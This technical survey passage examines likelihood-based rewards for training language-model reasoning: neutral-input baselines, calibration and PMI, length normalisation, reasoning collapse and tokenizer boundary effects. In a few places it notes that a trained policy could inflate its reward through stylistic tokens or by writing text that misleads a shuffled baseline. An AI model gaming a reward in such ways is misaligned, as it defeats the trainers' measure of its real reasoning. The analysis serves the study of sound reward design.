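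Descriptions of a no-reasoning score can leave the exact input unclear. Yu and colleagues define RLPR's base score as the result of "directly decoding the reference answer" without the reasoning, which could mean the input is the bare question or that it includes an empty pair of tags. Kwiatkowski and colleagues report a reasoning length of five tokens, including formatting, for their models trained to answer directly, so those models apparently still had some of the usual format before the answer.

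Formatting can affect training. Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with three prompt templates. RLPR performed similarly with all three, while VeriFree's performance dropped by 8.0 points at step 400 with its own template. The two methods differ in more than the base score, so this does not show that subtraction made RLPR more robust. For Gemma and Llama models, they removed the reasoning tags from the template because the tags degraded the models' output. A placebo that suits one family of models may therefore not suit another.

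In group-relative training, the other rollouts already act as a control for format. They answer the same question and usually have the same layout, so subtracting their average removes most of what a context earns for looking right. JEPO, a method by Tang and colleagues (2025) that Kwiatkowski and colleagues also tested, builds its reward on this comparison. It takes the logarithm of the target's average probability over the group and subtracts the same quantity computed without rollout i:

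$$A_i = \log \frac{1}{G} \sum_{j=1}^{G} \pi(y^* \mid x, z_j) - \log \frac{1}{G-1} \sum_{j \neq i} \pi(y^* \mid x, z_j)$$

For contexts A to D, the advantages are 0.06, 0.47, −0.13 and −0.26. The filler's advantage is negative without any placebo pass. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found no strong difference between JEPO and the plain log-probability reward when the models always chose the most probable token. But comparing a rollout with other rollouts cannot show whether reasoning helped at all, because all of them contain reasoning.

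### Calibration with content-free inputs

Researchers had studied neutral inputs several years earlier as a way to correct GPT-3's answers. They put a few solved examples in the prompt and took the most probable label as the model's answer. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) showed that the accuracy of this method was unstable. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences to classify as positive or negative, changing the order of the examples could move a 2.7-billion-parameter model from 54.3 to 93.4 percent accuracy.

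"Calibrate Before Use" attributes the instability of GPT-3's few-shot accuracy to a bias toward labels that are common in the prompt's examples, near the end of the prompt, or common in the pretraining data. On DBPedia, which has equal numbers of texts on 14 topics, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

To measure these preferences, Zhao and colleagues kept the prompt and its examples but replaced the text to classify with "N/A". An unbiased model would give each sentiment label a probability of 50 percent, but in one example GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8 percent. Their correction, *contextual calibration*, divides each label's probability by its probability after the content-free input:

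$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_i \frac{p_i}{p_i^{\text{cf}}}$$

Suppose a model assigns a review 60 percent for "Positive" and 40 percent for "Negative". Dividing these by 0.618 and 0.382, the probabilities it assigns the two labels when the input is "N/A", gives 0.97 and 1.05, so the answer changes to "Negative". The logarithm of each ratio has the same form as the gain, with "N/A" in place of the missing context.

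With four examples in the prompt, calibration raised the 2.7-billion-parameter model's average on SST-2 from 59.1 to 79.9 percent. On AGNews, a news-topic test, it raised the largest GPT-3 from 61.0 to 85.9 percent. It occasionally lowered scores. When the task was to find departure dates in flight requests, a 13-billion-parameter model with one example fell from 97.9 to 95.5 percent.

Zhao and colleagues also tried subtracting the content-free probabilities instead of dividing by them. Subtraction worked better for generating text, where the correction covers about 50,000 tokens, and division worked better for classification. Division may have done worse on text generation because it greatly magnifies small errors in the probabilities of rare tokens.

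They then compared different neutral inputs directly. The SST-2 tests had one example in the prompt and the AGNews tests had none.

| Content-free input | SST-2 accuracy (%) | AGNews accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "the man." | 79.4 | 62.0 |
| Random letters | 79.3 | 64.5 |
| Average of "N/A", mask placeholder and empty string | 79.0 | 66.5 |
| Random letters and digits | 78.4 | 65.5 |
| "abc" | 77.5 | 57.3 |
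| A mask placeholder | 74.5 | 63.8 |
| "N/A" | 74.2 | 64.5 |
| Empty string | 72.9 | 64.7 |
| "the" | 69.1 | 59.0 |
| No calibration | 66.5 | 48.5 |

Calibrating with any of these inputs beat not calibrating, but accuracy still varied between inputs by about ten points on SST-2 and nine on AGNews. No single input was best on both, and "abc" was among the better choices on SST-2 but the worst on AGNews. Averaging "N/A", the mask placeholder and the empty string did better than any of the three alone, which suggests that a researcher who needs a neutral baseline should average several inputs.

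### Domain-conditional PMI

Holtzman and colleagues call their correction for rare wordings *domain-conditional PMI*. The generic phrase in the denominator is the *domain premise*, a short string that identifies the kind of task:

$$\text{PMI}_{\text{DC}}(x, y) = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x_{\text{domain}})}$$

The domain premise is usually the end of the prompt. For "The bar closed because", it is "because", which shows that a cause comes next but leaves out what happened, so the score measures how much the specific event contributes. An empty string would also remove the information about what kind of task it is.

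GPT-3's developers had used a score similar to domain-conditional PMI, with the cue "A:", but reported it on only three datasets. Holtzman and colleagues tested domain-conditional PMI with eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models on 16 tests drawn from 13 datasets. It had the best or joint-best accuracy on 62.5 to 87 percent of the tests, depending on the model. It also scored higher than contextual calibration in nine of ten direct comparisons, which covered five tests and two sizes of GPT-3.

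Using a domain premise did not make the results much less sensitive to the prompt. Across 15 templates for SST-2, it raised the average accuracy of all eight models, but for GPT-3 the standard deviation between templates remained between 13.6 and 16.1 points. Contextual calibration did reduce this variation in Zhao and colleagues' tests. Its neutral pass keeps the whole prompt format, while a domain premise keeps only a few words, so contextual calibration may capture more of the format's effect. The experiments also differed in other ways, such as the number of examples in the prompt.

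In COPA, a test of cause and effect, a model normally chooses between two continuations of one sentence. Holtzman and colleagues reversed the items so that the model chose between two contexts for one fixed continuation, which makes this experiment especially close to the reward setting. On each model, raw probability, average log-probability and domain-conditional PMI then gave the same accuracy, for example 83.6 percent on the largest. A fixed continuation has only one neutral score, so subtracting it cannot change which context scores higher. For the same reason, accuracy gains on multiple-choice tests are not evidence that subtracting a neutral score improves training with a fixed reference answer.

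### When the neutral input is not neutral

A placeholder with no relevant information can still influence a prediction. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes this in textual entailment, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Replacing both sentences with "N/A" makes them identical, and identical sentences entail each other. This biases the model toward "entailment", so the correction pushes predictions too far away from that label. A likelihood reward could have a similar problem if the question is "Which side effects did the patients report?" and the reference answer is "None". Replacing the context with "N/A" might raise that answer's probability and hide a real gain from the context.

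*Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) replaces "N/A" with random words from the task's own texts, using about as many words as an average input. In a hate-speech task, a model's bias toward the label "hate" gradually decreased as more of these words were used, while random English words did not remove it effectively. The subject matter alone had made the label more likely, which is the topic step in the earlier sum, and a few words were not enough to represent that subject matter.

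*Batch Calibration* found that random words can fail too. When the prompt contains solved examples, a model may pick up accidental connections between them and the random words. On QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question, neither "N/A" nor random words removed the bias. Bias seems hardest to remove in tasks that depend on how two texts relate, and judging an answer given some reasoning is probably one of these tasks.

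Correcting for a neutral score can also remove useful evidence. Holtzman and colleagues' method, domain-conditional PMI, did poorly on the easier part of ARC and on HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the most plausible continuation of a passage. On HellaSwag, the largest GPT-3 scored 57.6 percent with raw probability, 53.5 with domain-conditional PMI and 77.2 with the average log-probability per token. Many of the wrong options are strange in themselves, so an option's plausibility on its own is good evidence, and dividing by the neutral score discards it.

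*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) mentions a case in which dividing by the answer's probability after "Answer:" or "A:" helped on only 5 of 17 datasets. It also suggests that the model's overall capability may determine whether PMI scoring helps.

Evaluators have not settled on one correction. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for evaluating language models, includes PMI as one of four options for scoring full-text answers. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) allows the neutral input to be an empty string, a beginning-of-text marker, or a cue such as "Answer:". *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) uses PMI with "Answer:" for the harder part of ARC, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, but divides the score by the number of characters for HellaSwag and the easier part of ARC. This split matches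 Holtzman and colleagues' findings on where PMI helped and where it hurt.

*How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) also treats PMI, character length and no correction as alternatives. Two of its evaluation setups, which differed in this correction and four other choices, ranked six Norwegian models in largely opposite orders. Neither setup used PMI, so the example shows how much evaluation choices can matter together, but not the effect of a particular neutral input.

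### Borrowed and shuffled reasoning

Reasoning borrowed from another problem is a more demanding control than filler because it looks like a real solution. If the target is just as likely after borrowed reasoning as after the original reasoning, the scorer is probably responding to the style or the subject. The contrastive term in the follow-up to VR-CLI is a related test, but it swaps the target and keeps the plan.

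Borrowed reasoning is a problem because it usually contains its own answer, which can strongly affect a model. Zhao and colleagues tested the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 on LAMA, a test of factual knowledge, with four solved examples in the prompt. The model repeated one of the four example answers in 50.2 percent of cases, although one of those answers was correct in only 24.7 percent. The excess was largest for the answers of later examples.

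If the placebo for 37 × 58 is a worked solution of 34 × 54 that ends in 1836, the scorer may assign more probability to "1836", and the probability of the correct "2146" might fall from 0.001 to 0.0001. Every context for the question would then gain another 2.30 nats because the baseline is too low, which is the problem the placebo was meant to solve. With yes-or-no questions, the borrowed answer will often match the reference by chance and make the baseline too high instead. Removing the final answer from the borrowed text or averaging over several texts would help, but intermediate results can still distort the scorer's probabilities.

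Shuffling the context avoids adding foreign content, but text with its words in random order is itself unfamiliar, and a scorer may predict the target poorly after it for that reason alone. Shuffling whole sentences keeps the text more natural but leaves a sentence such as "37 × 58 = 2146" intact, so the scorer can still use it. The two methods measure different things, so a researcher should specify which one produced a result.

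Shuffled baselines and filler matched to each context's length both differ from rollout to rollout, so they do not cancel within a group. With shuffling, this could be an advantage. If shuffling the bare assertion B lowered the target's probability only from 0.97 to 0.90, B's gain over its shuffled version would be 0.07 nats, compared with 0.18 for the reasoning in A, so the reasoning would now rank first.

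Shuffling the context seems better suited to checking a finished model than to training one, because using it in a reward would have serious side effects. A retrieved fact that is just as informative in any order would receive almost no reward. The policy could also raise its reward by writing text that becomes misleading when shuffled, since its text would affect both scores. With length-matched filler, the policy can affect the baseline only through the length of the context.

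Even a clear difference between real and borrowed reasoning does not show that the scorer responds to the right feature of the text. *Consistency Without Alignment* (Huynh, 2026) demonstrates this in a game where a model must hint at two hidden objects by choosing one option from a fixed menu. Huynh tested seven language models with three scoring rules, and in all 21 combinations the choices depended reliably on the objects. But on a scale from choosing the best description to choosing the most informative hint, eight of the combinations were statistically indistinguishable from random choice. Huynh could detect this only because the game is small enough to compute the ideal choices exactly. Most written reasoning has no such independent reference.

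### The cost of extra passes

A placebo adds little compute when all rollouts for a prompt share it. At each step, RLPR samples eight responses to each of 768 prompts and scores the reference answer after all 6,144 of them. A bare-question baseline adds 768 passes, or 12.5 percent, and averaging three neutral inputs adds 2,304. These passes are also shorter because their inputs contain no reasoning.

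Computing a shuffled baseline for every response doubles the number of passes to 12,288, and each added pass is as long as the original. One random order may be unusually good or bad, so a reliable estimate would need several. For monitoring, a researcher could run these controls on a small sample of prompts every few hundred steps.

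## How length distorts the comparison

Both scoring passes use the same target, but only one includes the generated context. The lengths of the target and the context can each distort the result. In a long target, small effects on many tokens can add up to more than a large effect on a few. A long context may make it harder to tell good reasoning from bad by the target's likelihood.

### Dividing by the number of target tokens

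A log-likelihood is a sum over tokens, so longer targets usually score lower. Piao and Park use the plain sum as their reward, while IGPO and MIG divide it by n, the number of tokens in the target. Dividing by n changes how much a prompt counts in training but not which context scores higher, because all rollouts for a prompt share the same n.

Suppose two rollouts differ by 0.1 nats on every target token. Their total scores differ by 0.5 nats if the target is a five-token answer and by 50 nats if it is a 500-token proof. A trainer that only subtracts the group mean would give the proof's rollouts advantages 100 times as large as the answer's. Dividing each score by the target length n puts the two prompts on the same scale, and so does GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

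Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared the sum with the per-token average and found little difference, although the choice could have mattered because their trainer does not divide by the standard deviation. On MATH, the Llama model answered 43.3 percent of problems correctly with the sum and 43.7 percent with the average, and the Qwen model answered 56.8 and 56.1 percent correctly. On two datasets with long answers, the sum did slightly better for both models, by at most about 0.006 nats per token, even though the test measured the per-token average. The paper reports no repeated runs for the long answers, so these differences may be noise.

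Dividing by n matters more when the software compares the gain with a fixed threshold or adds it to another reward. With a threshold of 0.5 nats on the total gain, a context for a 500-token proof passes if it adds an average of 0.001 nats per token.

Length also matters when the target can vary. MIG allows several equivalent reference answers and uses the one with the highest average log-probability. Wang and colleagues divide by length so that a longer answer does not score lower just for having more tokens. Suppose the scorer gives a one-token answer a probability of 0.5, and each token of a four-token answer a probability of 0.6. The longer answer has the higher average log-probability (−0.51 versus −0.69 nats per token), but the shorter one has the higher total (−0.69 versus −2.04 nats). The shorter answer is almost four times as probable, so the average does not measure how probable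 each answer is as a whole. This issue does not affect Wang and colleagues' main task-specific results, because they use a single reference answer.

### Averaging probabilities instead of logarithms

Unlike division by n, averaging the token probabilities themselves can change the order of contexts for the same prompt.

| Token probabilities | Mean probability | Log-likelihood (nats) | Sequence probability |
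|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | −1.39 | 0.25 |
| 0.99, 0.05 | 0.52 | −3.01 | 0.05 |

The mean probability is higher for the second context, although the model is five times less likely to write the whole target after it. Raising a token's probability by 0.04 increases the mean by the same amount whatever the starting probability, but it increases the logarithm more when the starting probability is low.

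Yu and colleagues chose the mean to limit the effect of single improbable tokens, which long references are more likely to contain. They also argue that VeriFree's restriction to short references reduces the variety of the training data.

The ablation seems to strongly support using the mean. Replacing it with "naive sequence likelihood" lowered accuracy from 55.4 to 33.5 percent on TheoremQA and from 56.5 to 34.2 percent on Minerva. The untrained model scored 41.4 and 37.6 percent, so training with this reward made the model worse. VeriFree also rewards the sequence probability, but it reached 47.6 and 49.0 percent with short references. This is consistent with long references being the cause, although the two training setups also differ in other ways.

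It is unclear which formula the ablation used. Yu and colleagues define sequence likelihood as the nth root of the product of the n token probabilities. But when they discuss the ablation, they write that raising one token's probability from 0.00001 to 0.0001 makes the reward ten times as large, which is true only without the root. With the root, the reward for a ten-token target would rise by 26 percent. Neither formula is a log-probability, so the ablation does not show that averaging probabilities works better than averaging logarithms.

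Kwiatkowski and colleagues did make that comparison and found that the accuracy of the model's most probable answer was about the same. But the trained models distributed their probability differently, as the next table shows for the Llama model on MATH.

| Reward | Most probable answer correct (%) | Sampled answer correct (%) | Perplexity of the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 43.3 | 34.7 | 2.21 |
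| Mean per-token probability | 44.0 | 38.4 | 2.95 |
| Sequence probability | 44.2 | 41.4 | 7.14 |
| 0-or-1 checker | 42.7 | 41.4 | 13.87 |

A log-probability reward penalises confident mistakes heavily, so the model learns to leave some probability on every plausible answer. This lowers the perplexity of the reference but makes a randomly sampled answer less likely to be correct. A sequence-probability reward is almost the same whether the model gives the reference a probability of 0.01 or zero. Mean per-token probability falls between these two rewards.

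### Small gains over a long target

Suppose only two tokens of a 100-token target depend on the reasoning, perhaps a number and the name of a theorem. A context that raises both their probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9 has a gain of 4.39 nats. Another context has no useful reasoning but uses the same vocabulary and notation as the target, which adds 0.1 nats to the log-probability of each of the other 98 tokens. Its gain is 9.8 nats, more than twice as large.

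Subtracting a baseline, even one with matching style, does not correct for this, because it takes the same amount from both contexts. Dividing by n gives 0.044 and 0.098 nats per token, the same ratio as before.

Averaging probabilities can make the problem worse. If the 98 tokens each start at a probability of 0.5, adding 0.1 nats raises them to about 0.55. The mean probability then rises by 0.052 for the stylistic context but only 0.016 for the reasoning. It would rise more for the reasoning only if the stylistic tokens started below about 0.16, and most words in fluent text are probably more predictable than that.

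Style can outweigh reasoning here because it shifts the log-probabilities of all 98 tokens in the same direction. If each one instead moved up or down by 0.1 nats at random, most of the changes would cancel, and the total would typically change by only about one nat.

VR-CLI's book chapters are an extreme case. Its highest reward requires a gain of 40.4 nats on a 2,000-token chapter. A plan could earn that reward either by raising the probability of 19 important tokens from 0.1 to 0.9 or by making every token about 2 percent more likely.

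### Weighting the informative tokens

*Direct Reasoning Optimization* (2025) addresses this dilution by giving some target tokens more weight than others. Its Reasoning Reflection Reward (R3) compares the likelihood of each target token across the rollouts for a prompt. A token whose likelihood varies a lot from one chain of reasoning to another gets a high weight, while one that is about equally likely after all of them gets a low weight. A weighting of this kind has the form

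$$R_i = \sum_{t=1}^{n} w_t\, s_{i,t}, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\kappa v_t}}{\sum_{u=1}^{n} e^{\kappa v_u}}$$

Here $s_{i,t}$ is the score of target token t after rollout i, $v_t$ is how much that token's likelihood varies between rollouts, and κ controls how strongly the weights favour tokens with higher $v_t$.

In the 100-token example, suppose each of the two reasoning-dependent tokens has a probability of 0.1 after half the rollouts and 0.9 after the rest, which gives a standard deviation of 0.4. The other 98 tokens have probabilities of 0.50 or 0.55, with a standard deviation of about 0.026. With equal weights, the two reasoning-dependent tokens get 2 percent of the total weight. They get 12 percent with κ = 5 and 46 percent with κ = 10. If the token scores are log-probabilities, κ = 5 is enough to rank the reasoning above the stylistic context, by 0.26 to 0.09.

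Weights proportional to the standard deviation would give the two tokens 24 percent. *Direct Reasoning Optimization* prefers the exponential form because direct normalisation can put too much emphasis on a few tokens. But depending on κ, the exponential form can put even more emphasis on a few tokens, as it does in this example.

In a simulation, R3 correlated much more strongly with the reasoning-dependent tokens than average log-probability or average probability did, particularly when those tokens made up less than 10 percent of the target. The simulation assumes that variable tokens are the ones that reflect reasoning, so it tests how well the formula detects them, but not whether they are the important tokens in real proofs or essays. The training experiments combine R3 with another selection method, which uses entropy to choose which reasoning tokens receive updates.

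A token's likelihood can also vary across rollouts for irrelevant reasons. If half the rollouts call an unknown quantity k and the other half call it m, the likelihood of every k in the reference proof will vary. A crucial step that every rollout misses will hardly vary in likelihood, so it gets little weight. This matters less than it may seem, because a token with the same score after every rollout wouldn't affect group-relative training anyway.

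A no-context score weighted the same way still cancels within a group. The no-context pass could have an effect if it determined the weights. For example, a trainer could ignore target tokens that already have a probability above 0.9 without reasoning. This would remove closing brackets and stock phrases, but not moderately predictable words that depend on style.

### Less discrimination after long contexts

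Context length can matter even when the target is a single token. *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning from Posterior Concentration* (Kao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the probability of the reference answer becomes a weaker indicator of correct reasoning as the reasoning gets longer. The paper calls this *posterior concentration*, where the posterior is the answer's probability given the reasoning.

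They sampled 128 questions each from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The untrained model Qwen3-4B-Base wrote eight responses of up to 1,536 tokens to each question. They fitted separate curves of answer probability against reasoning length for correct and incorrect responses. On both datasets, the two curves got closer at longer lengths. The variance of the probabilities also fell with length, both over all responses and among the eight responses to the same question.

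The low variance might come from question difficulty rather than long reasoning. Models tend to write more on harder questions, and on a very hard question the reference answer may be improbable after every response. The variance would then be low because all the probabilities are close to zero. Comparing variance within groups does not rule this out, since it still compares questions with short responses to different questions with long ones. The length limit may also have cut off some of the longest responses before they reached an answer. A stronger test would compare short and long reasoning on the same question.

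Another of their experiments is consistent with question difficulty playing a role. They added "In short, the answer is" directly after each question, with no reasoning in between, and measured the model's uncertainty about the next few tokens. Throughout 100 steps of training, the model was more uncertain on questions whose rollouts were long and had similar rewards.

Kao and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. The log-probability of an answer after a context is a difference between two log-likelihoods:

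$$\log \pi(y^* \mid x, z) = \log \pi(z, y^* \mid x) - \log \pi(z \mid x)$$

Earlier research found that long texts from the same model tend to have similar log-likelihoods per token, close to the negative of the model's average entropy. Let $H_L$ be the expected total entropy of the first L tokens. For a context of length L and a target of length n, the difference becomes

$$\log \pi(y^* \mid x, z) = -(H_{L+n} - H_L) + \rho(z)$$

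The first term depends only on the lengths, and ρ(z) contains everything specific to this context. Kao and colleagues prove that if the average entropy per token eventually stops rising, the first term is nearly the same for most pairs of contexts with similar lengths. They then assume that the difference in ρ between two contexts approaches zero as the contexts get longer, and it follows that the answer probabilities become similar.

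Most of the argument depends on that assumption. For two contexts of equal length, the first term cancels exactly and the difference in ρ is the difference in the answer's log-probability, so assuming that this difference vanishes is assuming the conclusion. The earlier research does not establish that it vanishes, because a deviation can become negligible per token while growing in total. A total deviation of 10 nats is 0.1 nats per token after 100 tokens and 0.01 after 1,000, but it still changes the answer's probability by a factor of about 22,000 if it falls on the answer. The earlier results are also about text that the model generates, and a reference answer after mistaken reasoning may be very unlike anything the model would write there. Kao and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question when the assumption holds. For now, posterior concentration is an empirical pattern seen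 in one small model on two sets of questions.

If the pattern holds, subtracting a no-context score does not restore the lost differences between rollouts. GRPO's division by the standard deviation enlarges the remaining differences, but if they no longer reflect reasoning quality, the division only amplifies noise.

### Shortening the reasoning selectively

Kao and colleagues' method, RLCPR, modifies RLPR in two ways. Before generating any reasoning, it skips some questions, mostly those with high uncertainty on the direct-answer test. In its main setting, it drops 20 percent of the least uncertain questions and 70 percent of the most uncertain, keeping 55 percent overall. After generation, it penalises the longer rollouts in a group, but only if all the rollouts are unusually long and the answer's probability hardly varies between them.

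On Qwen3-4B-Base, RLCPR averaged 58.0 percent on seven benchmarks, compared with 56.2 percent for RLPR. It scored higher on six of them but lower on GPQA-Diamond (40.7 percent versus 43.4), perhaps because it trains less on difficult questions and discourages long reasoning. After 320 training steps, it had generated only 0.75 billion tokens, compared with 1.99 billion for RLPR, and was already more accurate on MMLU-Pro.

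The cause of the improvement is less clear from the ablations. On MATH-500, the baseline scored 78.9 percent. Adding only the length penalty gave 79.5, adding only the question filter gave 76.9, and adding both gave 82.9. Applying the length penalty to every group lowered TheoremQA from 61.1 to 57.6 percent, which supports applying it selectively. But TheoremQA also varied widely and irregularly with the penalty's weight, scoring 55.2 percent at 0.2, 61.1 at 0.5 and 59.5 at 1.0. The lowest of these is below RLPR's 57.1, so some of the variation may be due to chance.

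In the groups where the penalty applies, it mostly replaces the signal from the answer's likelihood with a preference for shorter reasoning. It does not make the likelihood more informative.

### Correlations within and across prompts

Yu and colleagues found almost no relationship between response length and the RLPR reward. The rank correlations they computed for each prompt averaged −0.060. Only 8 percent of prompts had a statistically significant correlation, and about 5 percent would be expected to by chance.

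This is weaker evidence than it seems. Each prompt had eight sampled responses, and with eight data points a rank correlation has to exceed about 0.74 to be significant. If the prompts were the same 100 as in the comparison with human judgements, the average correlation has a standard error of about 0.04, so the result would fit either no relationship or a weak tendency for longer responses to score lower.

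A near-zero correlation between length and reward also does not rule out posterior concentration. If two short responses have rewards of 0.1 and 0.9 and two long ones both have 0.5, the correlation is zero, but the reward cannot be used to rank the long responses.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues studied length with far more data per prompt, generating 1,000 chains of thought for each of 200 problems, 100 from each of two datasets. They correlated the length of the reasoning with the log-probability of the reference answer under the untrained Llama model. On mathematical proofs, the correlation was slightly positive across all problems pooled together, but clearly negative within individual problems.

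The correlation between reasoning length and score can have one sign within each target and the opposite sign across all targets, because some targets are easier to predict than others. Suppose one proof scores −1.0 nats per token after 400 tokens of reasoning and −1.1 after 500, while a harder proof scores −1.4 after 100 tokens and −1.5 after 200. Each proof scores worse with longer reasoning, but when all four scores are pooled, longer reasoning appears to be better.

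Subtracting the no-context baseline helps here. If the two proofs score −1.05 and −1.45 nats per token without any reasoning, each proof has a gain of 0.05 with the shorter reasoning and −0.05 with the longer, and the pooled correlation with length becomes negative too. Group-relative training would favour the shorter reasoning with or without the subtraction.

The correlation with length also depends on the choice of reward. Within MATH problems, it was negative for log-probability and slightly positive for plain probability. This matches training, where reasoning initially became shorter with the log-probability reward but not with the sequence probability. It may also partly explain Yu and colleagues' weaker result, since they used mean probabilities and responses from a model that had already learned to reason.

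### Reasoning that shrinks to almost nothing

On short mathematical answers, reasoning length drops only temporarily. The Qwen model's reasoning on MATH grew from 222 tokens before log-probability training to 381 after it. On long targets, reasoning length never recovered. The next table shows the results for proofs and for Alpaca, a set of general instructions with mostly long answers. The last two columns are average log-probabilities per target token.

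| Model and data | Tokens of reasoning before training | After log-probability training | Score with log-probability training | Score of a model fine-tuned without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, proofs | 474 | 9.1 | −1.1124 | −1.1127 |
| Qwen, proofs | 226 | 5.3 | −1.0174 | −1.0172 |
| Llama, Alpaca | 134 | 14.2 | −0.9397 | −0.9381 |
| Qwen, Alpaca | 84 | 16.7 | −0.8903 | −0.8905 |

About five of the remaining tokens are formatting, so the Llama model wrote only about four tokens of reasoning per proof. In all four cases, the final score nearly matches that of ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answers.

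The negative correlation within prompts explains why the reasoning starts to shrink. If every context makes the target less likely, the policy can raise its gain to about zero by writing nothing. A no-context baseline shows that the contexts are harmful but gives the policy no reason to write longer ones. A floor at zero would give harmful and empty contexts the same reward. This would remove the pressure to shorten contexts, but also any incentive to improve them until one beats the baseline.

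Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest several reasons why useful reasoning does not develop later. One is that long reasoning takes longer to learn, because it is harder to determine which of several hundred tokens improved the result. That could explain the drop and recovery on short answers, but not why the drop occurs with the log-probability and not the sequence probability. If this explanation is right, preventing the collapse should help.

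Another possibility is that only a long answer has enough tokens for the network to reason internally while it processes the answer. Teacher forcing may contribute too. When the scorer predicts the tenth line of a proof, it has already received nine correct lines, so separate reasoning has little left to add. Kwiatkowski and colleagues propose testing targets of intermediate length to see where reasoning stops helping.

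They tried three ways to stop the collapse. One was a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model. Another was a penalty on short reasoning:

$$R_{\text{length}} = r \cdot \min(|z| - l_0,\, 0)$$

A context with fewer than $l_0$ tokens loses r in reward for each missing token. They tried thresholds of 100, 150, 300 and 500, and set r to roughly offset the reward the model had gained by shortening its reasoning in the first 40 steps. For example, if the reward had risen by 20 while the length fell by 400 tokens, r would be 0.05. Both penalties kept the reasoning longer, but the reference answers became less likely. The third remedy was to get the model used to answering after its own reasoning before reinforcement learning began. This partly prevented the collapse but did not improve on direct fine-tuning.

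The collapse may depend on the training budget. Kwiatkowski and colleagues note that Tang and colleagues' JEPO eventually did better than direct fine-tuning on long answers. Tang and colleagues trained for about ten times as long, with larger batches and a lower learning rate.

The scores of −1.1124 and −1.1127 come from different models, so the difference of 0.0003 nats per token does not measure the gain from the remaining reasoning. The first model was trained by reinforcement learning, and the second was fine-tuned without reasoning. To measure the gain, the first model would have to score the same proofs again without its nine tokens of reasoning. The gain might be close to zero, or it might be much larger if the model has come to depend on those tokens as a signal that the answer comes next.

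## How tokenization and answer wording distort the comparison

The gain compares one target's probability in two scoring passes, so it is meaningful only if both passes score the same tokens. Tokenization can make them differ, because the target's first token may depend on the character before it. Wording can also distort the gain, because the reference is usually one of several ways to write the answer, and a context can make that wording more likely without making a correct answer more likely.

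### A stray space before the target

The *tokenizer*, the software that splits text into tokens, usually attaches a space to the word after it, so "␣one" (where ␣ marks a space) and "one" are different tokens. A text can usually be split in many ways, but the tokenizer always produces the same split, called the *canonical* tokenization, and the model is rarely trained on any other.

*From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues, 2024) shows what this does to the proverb "In the kingdom of the blind, the one-eyed man is king". The numbers in brackets are GPT-2's token ids.

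| Text before the target | Its last tokens | Target token | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| …blind, the | "," (11), "␣the" (262) | "␣one" (530) | 0.98 |
| …blind, the␣ | "␣the" (262), "␣" (220) | "one" (505) | 0.0000005 |

Both rows spell the same words. If the generated context were only that space, its gain would be −14.5 nats. If the stray space were in the baseline pass instead, a context that added nothing would gain 14.5 nats, more than twice the 5.99 nats that written working gained for 37 × 58. A character-level model would give "one" a probability of at least 0.98 after the space, because a space only rules out continuations that start with something else. GPT-2's probability is so low because a space before "one" is normally part of the word's token, so a separate space token suggests that other text follows.

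The end of the context can also merge with the start of the target in a single token. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, give the example of "natural language processin" followed by "g". The tokenizer for a small Llama 3.2 model normally encodes "␣processing" as one token, but a boundary before the "g" forces the split "␣process", "in", "g". The model gives this "g" a probability of 0.002, and the whole text is about 30 million times less probable than with the normal tokenization.

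English answers usually avoid this problem if the text before them ends in a complete word with no trailing space. The problem is more likely in Chinese and code. Xu and colleagues found that 14 to 25 percent of word boundaries in Chinese fall inside a token, depending on the tokenizer. In code, where a sequence such as "():" can be a single token, at least half of the boundaries after punctuation marks fall inside a token for six of the seven tokenizers they tested. When they asked models to repeat a sentence and gave them its beginning, accuracy was 60 to 95 points lower if the beginning stopped at a boundary inside a token than if it stopped at a token boundary, and larger models did no better.

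### Fixing the boundary

In group-relative training, a boundary error in the baseline pass cancels along with the rest of the baseline. An error in the pass with the context does not cancel if rollouts end differently. A rollout that ends in a stray space could score many nats below the others regardless of its reasoning, and the policy would then be trained on which character to end with.

An answer tag does not guarantee a token boundary before the reference answer. In VeriFree, the reference follows the tag "<answer>", and the tokenizer may merge the ">" with the text after it. Zhou and colleagues therefore end the reasoning at "<answer" and count the ">" as part of the text after the boundary. Standard vocabularies have no token containing "r>", so a token boundary always falls between the "r" and the ">". They did not add a new special token because the base model would never have seen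 it in pretraining. When they split at the full tag instead, training a 1.7-billion-parameter model became unstable. They attribute this to token sequences that the policy would not have produced itself.

MIG has the same difficulty with the markers that separate its reasoning steps, because a marker's tokens depend on the surrounding text. Wang and colleagues therefore search for several versions of each marker, with different spaces and line breaks. A rollout with no recognised marker gets no step or format reward, so a parser that missed some versions would penalise sound reasoning.

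*Token healing* is a common remedy when generating text. The software removes the last token of the prompt and requires the next token to start with the removed text. This recovers the proverb, but removing one token is not always enough. GPT-2 splits "Hello, worl" into "Hello", ",", "␣wor" and "l", so removing "l" leaves "␣wor" in place, and the model still cannot produce the single token "␣world". In *Getting the most out of your tokenizer for pre-training and domain adaptation* (2024), token healing made very little difference to coding results with the Llama and GPT-4 tokenizers. Without token healing, the model with a third tokenizer wrote almost no valid code, probably because the prompt ended inside a learned token.

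For a fixed target, moving the boundary between the prompt and the target is simpler. The evaluation software in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* does this by moving any trailing space from the prompt to the start of the target.

### Where the target ends

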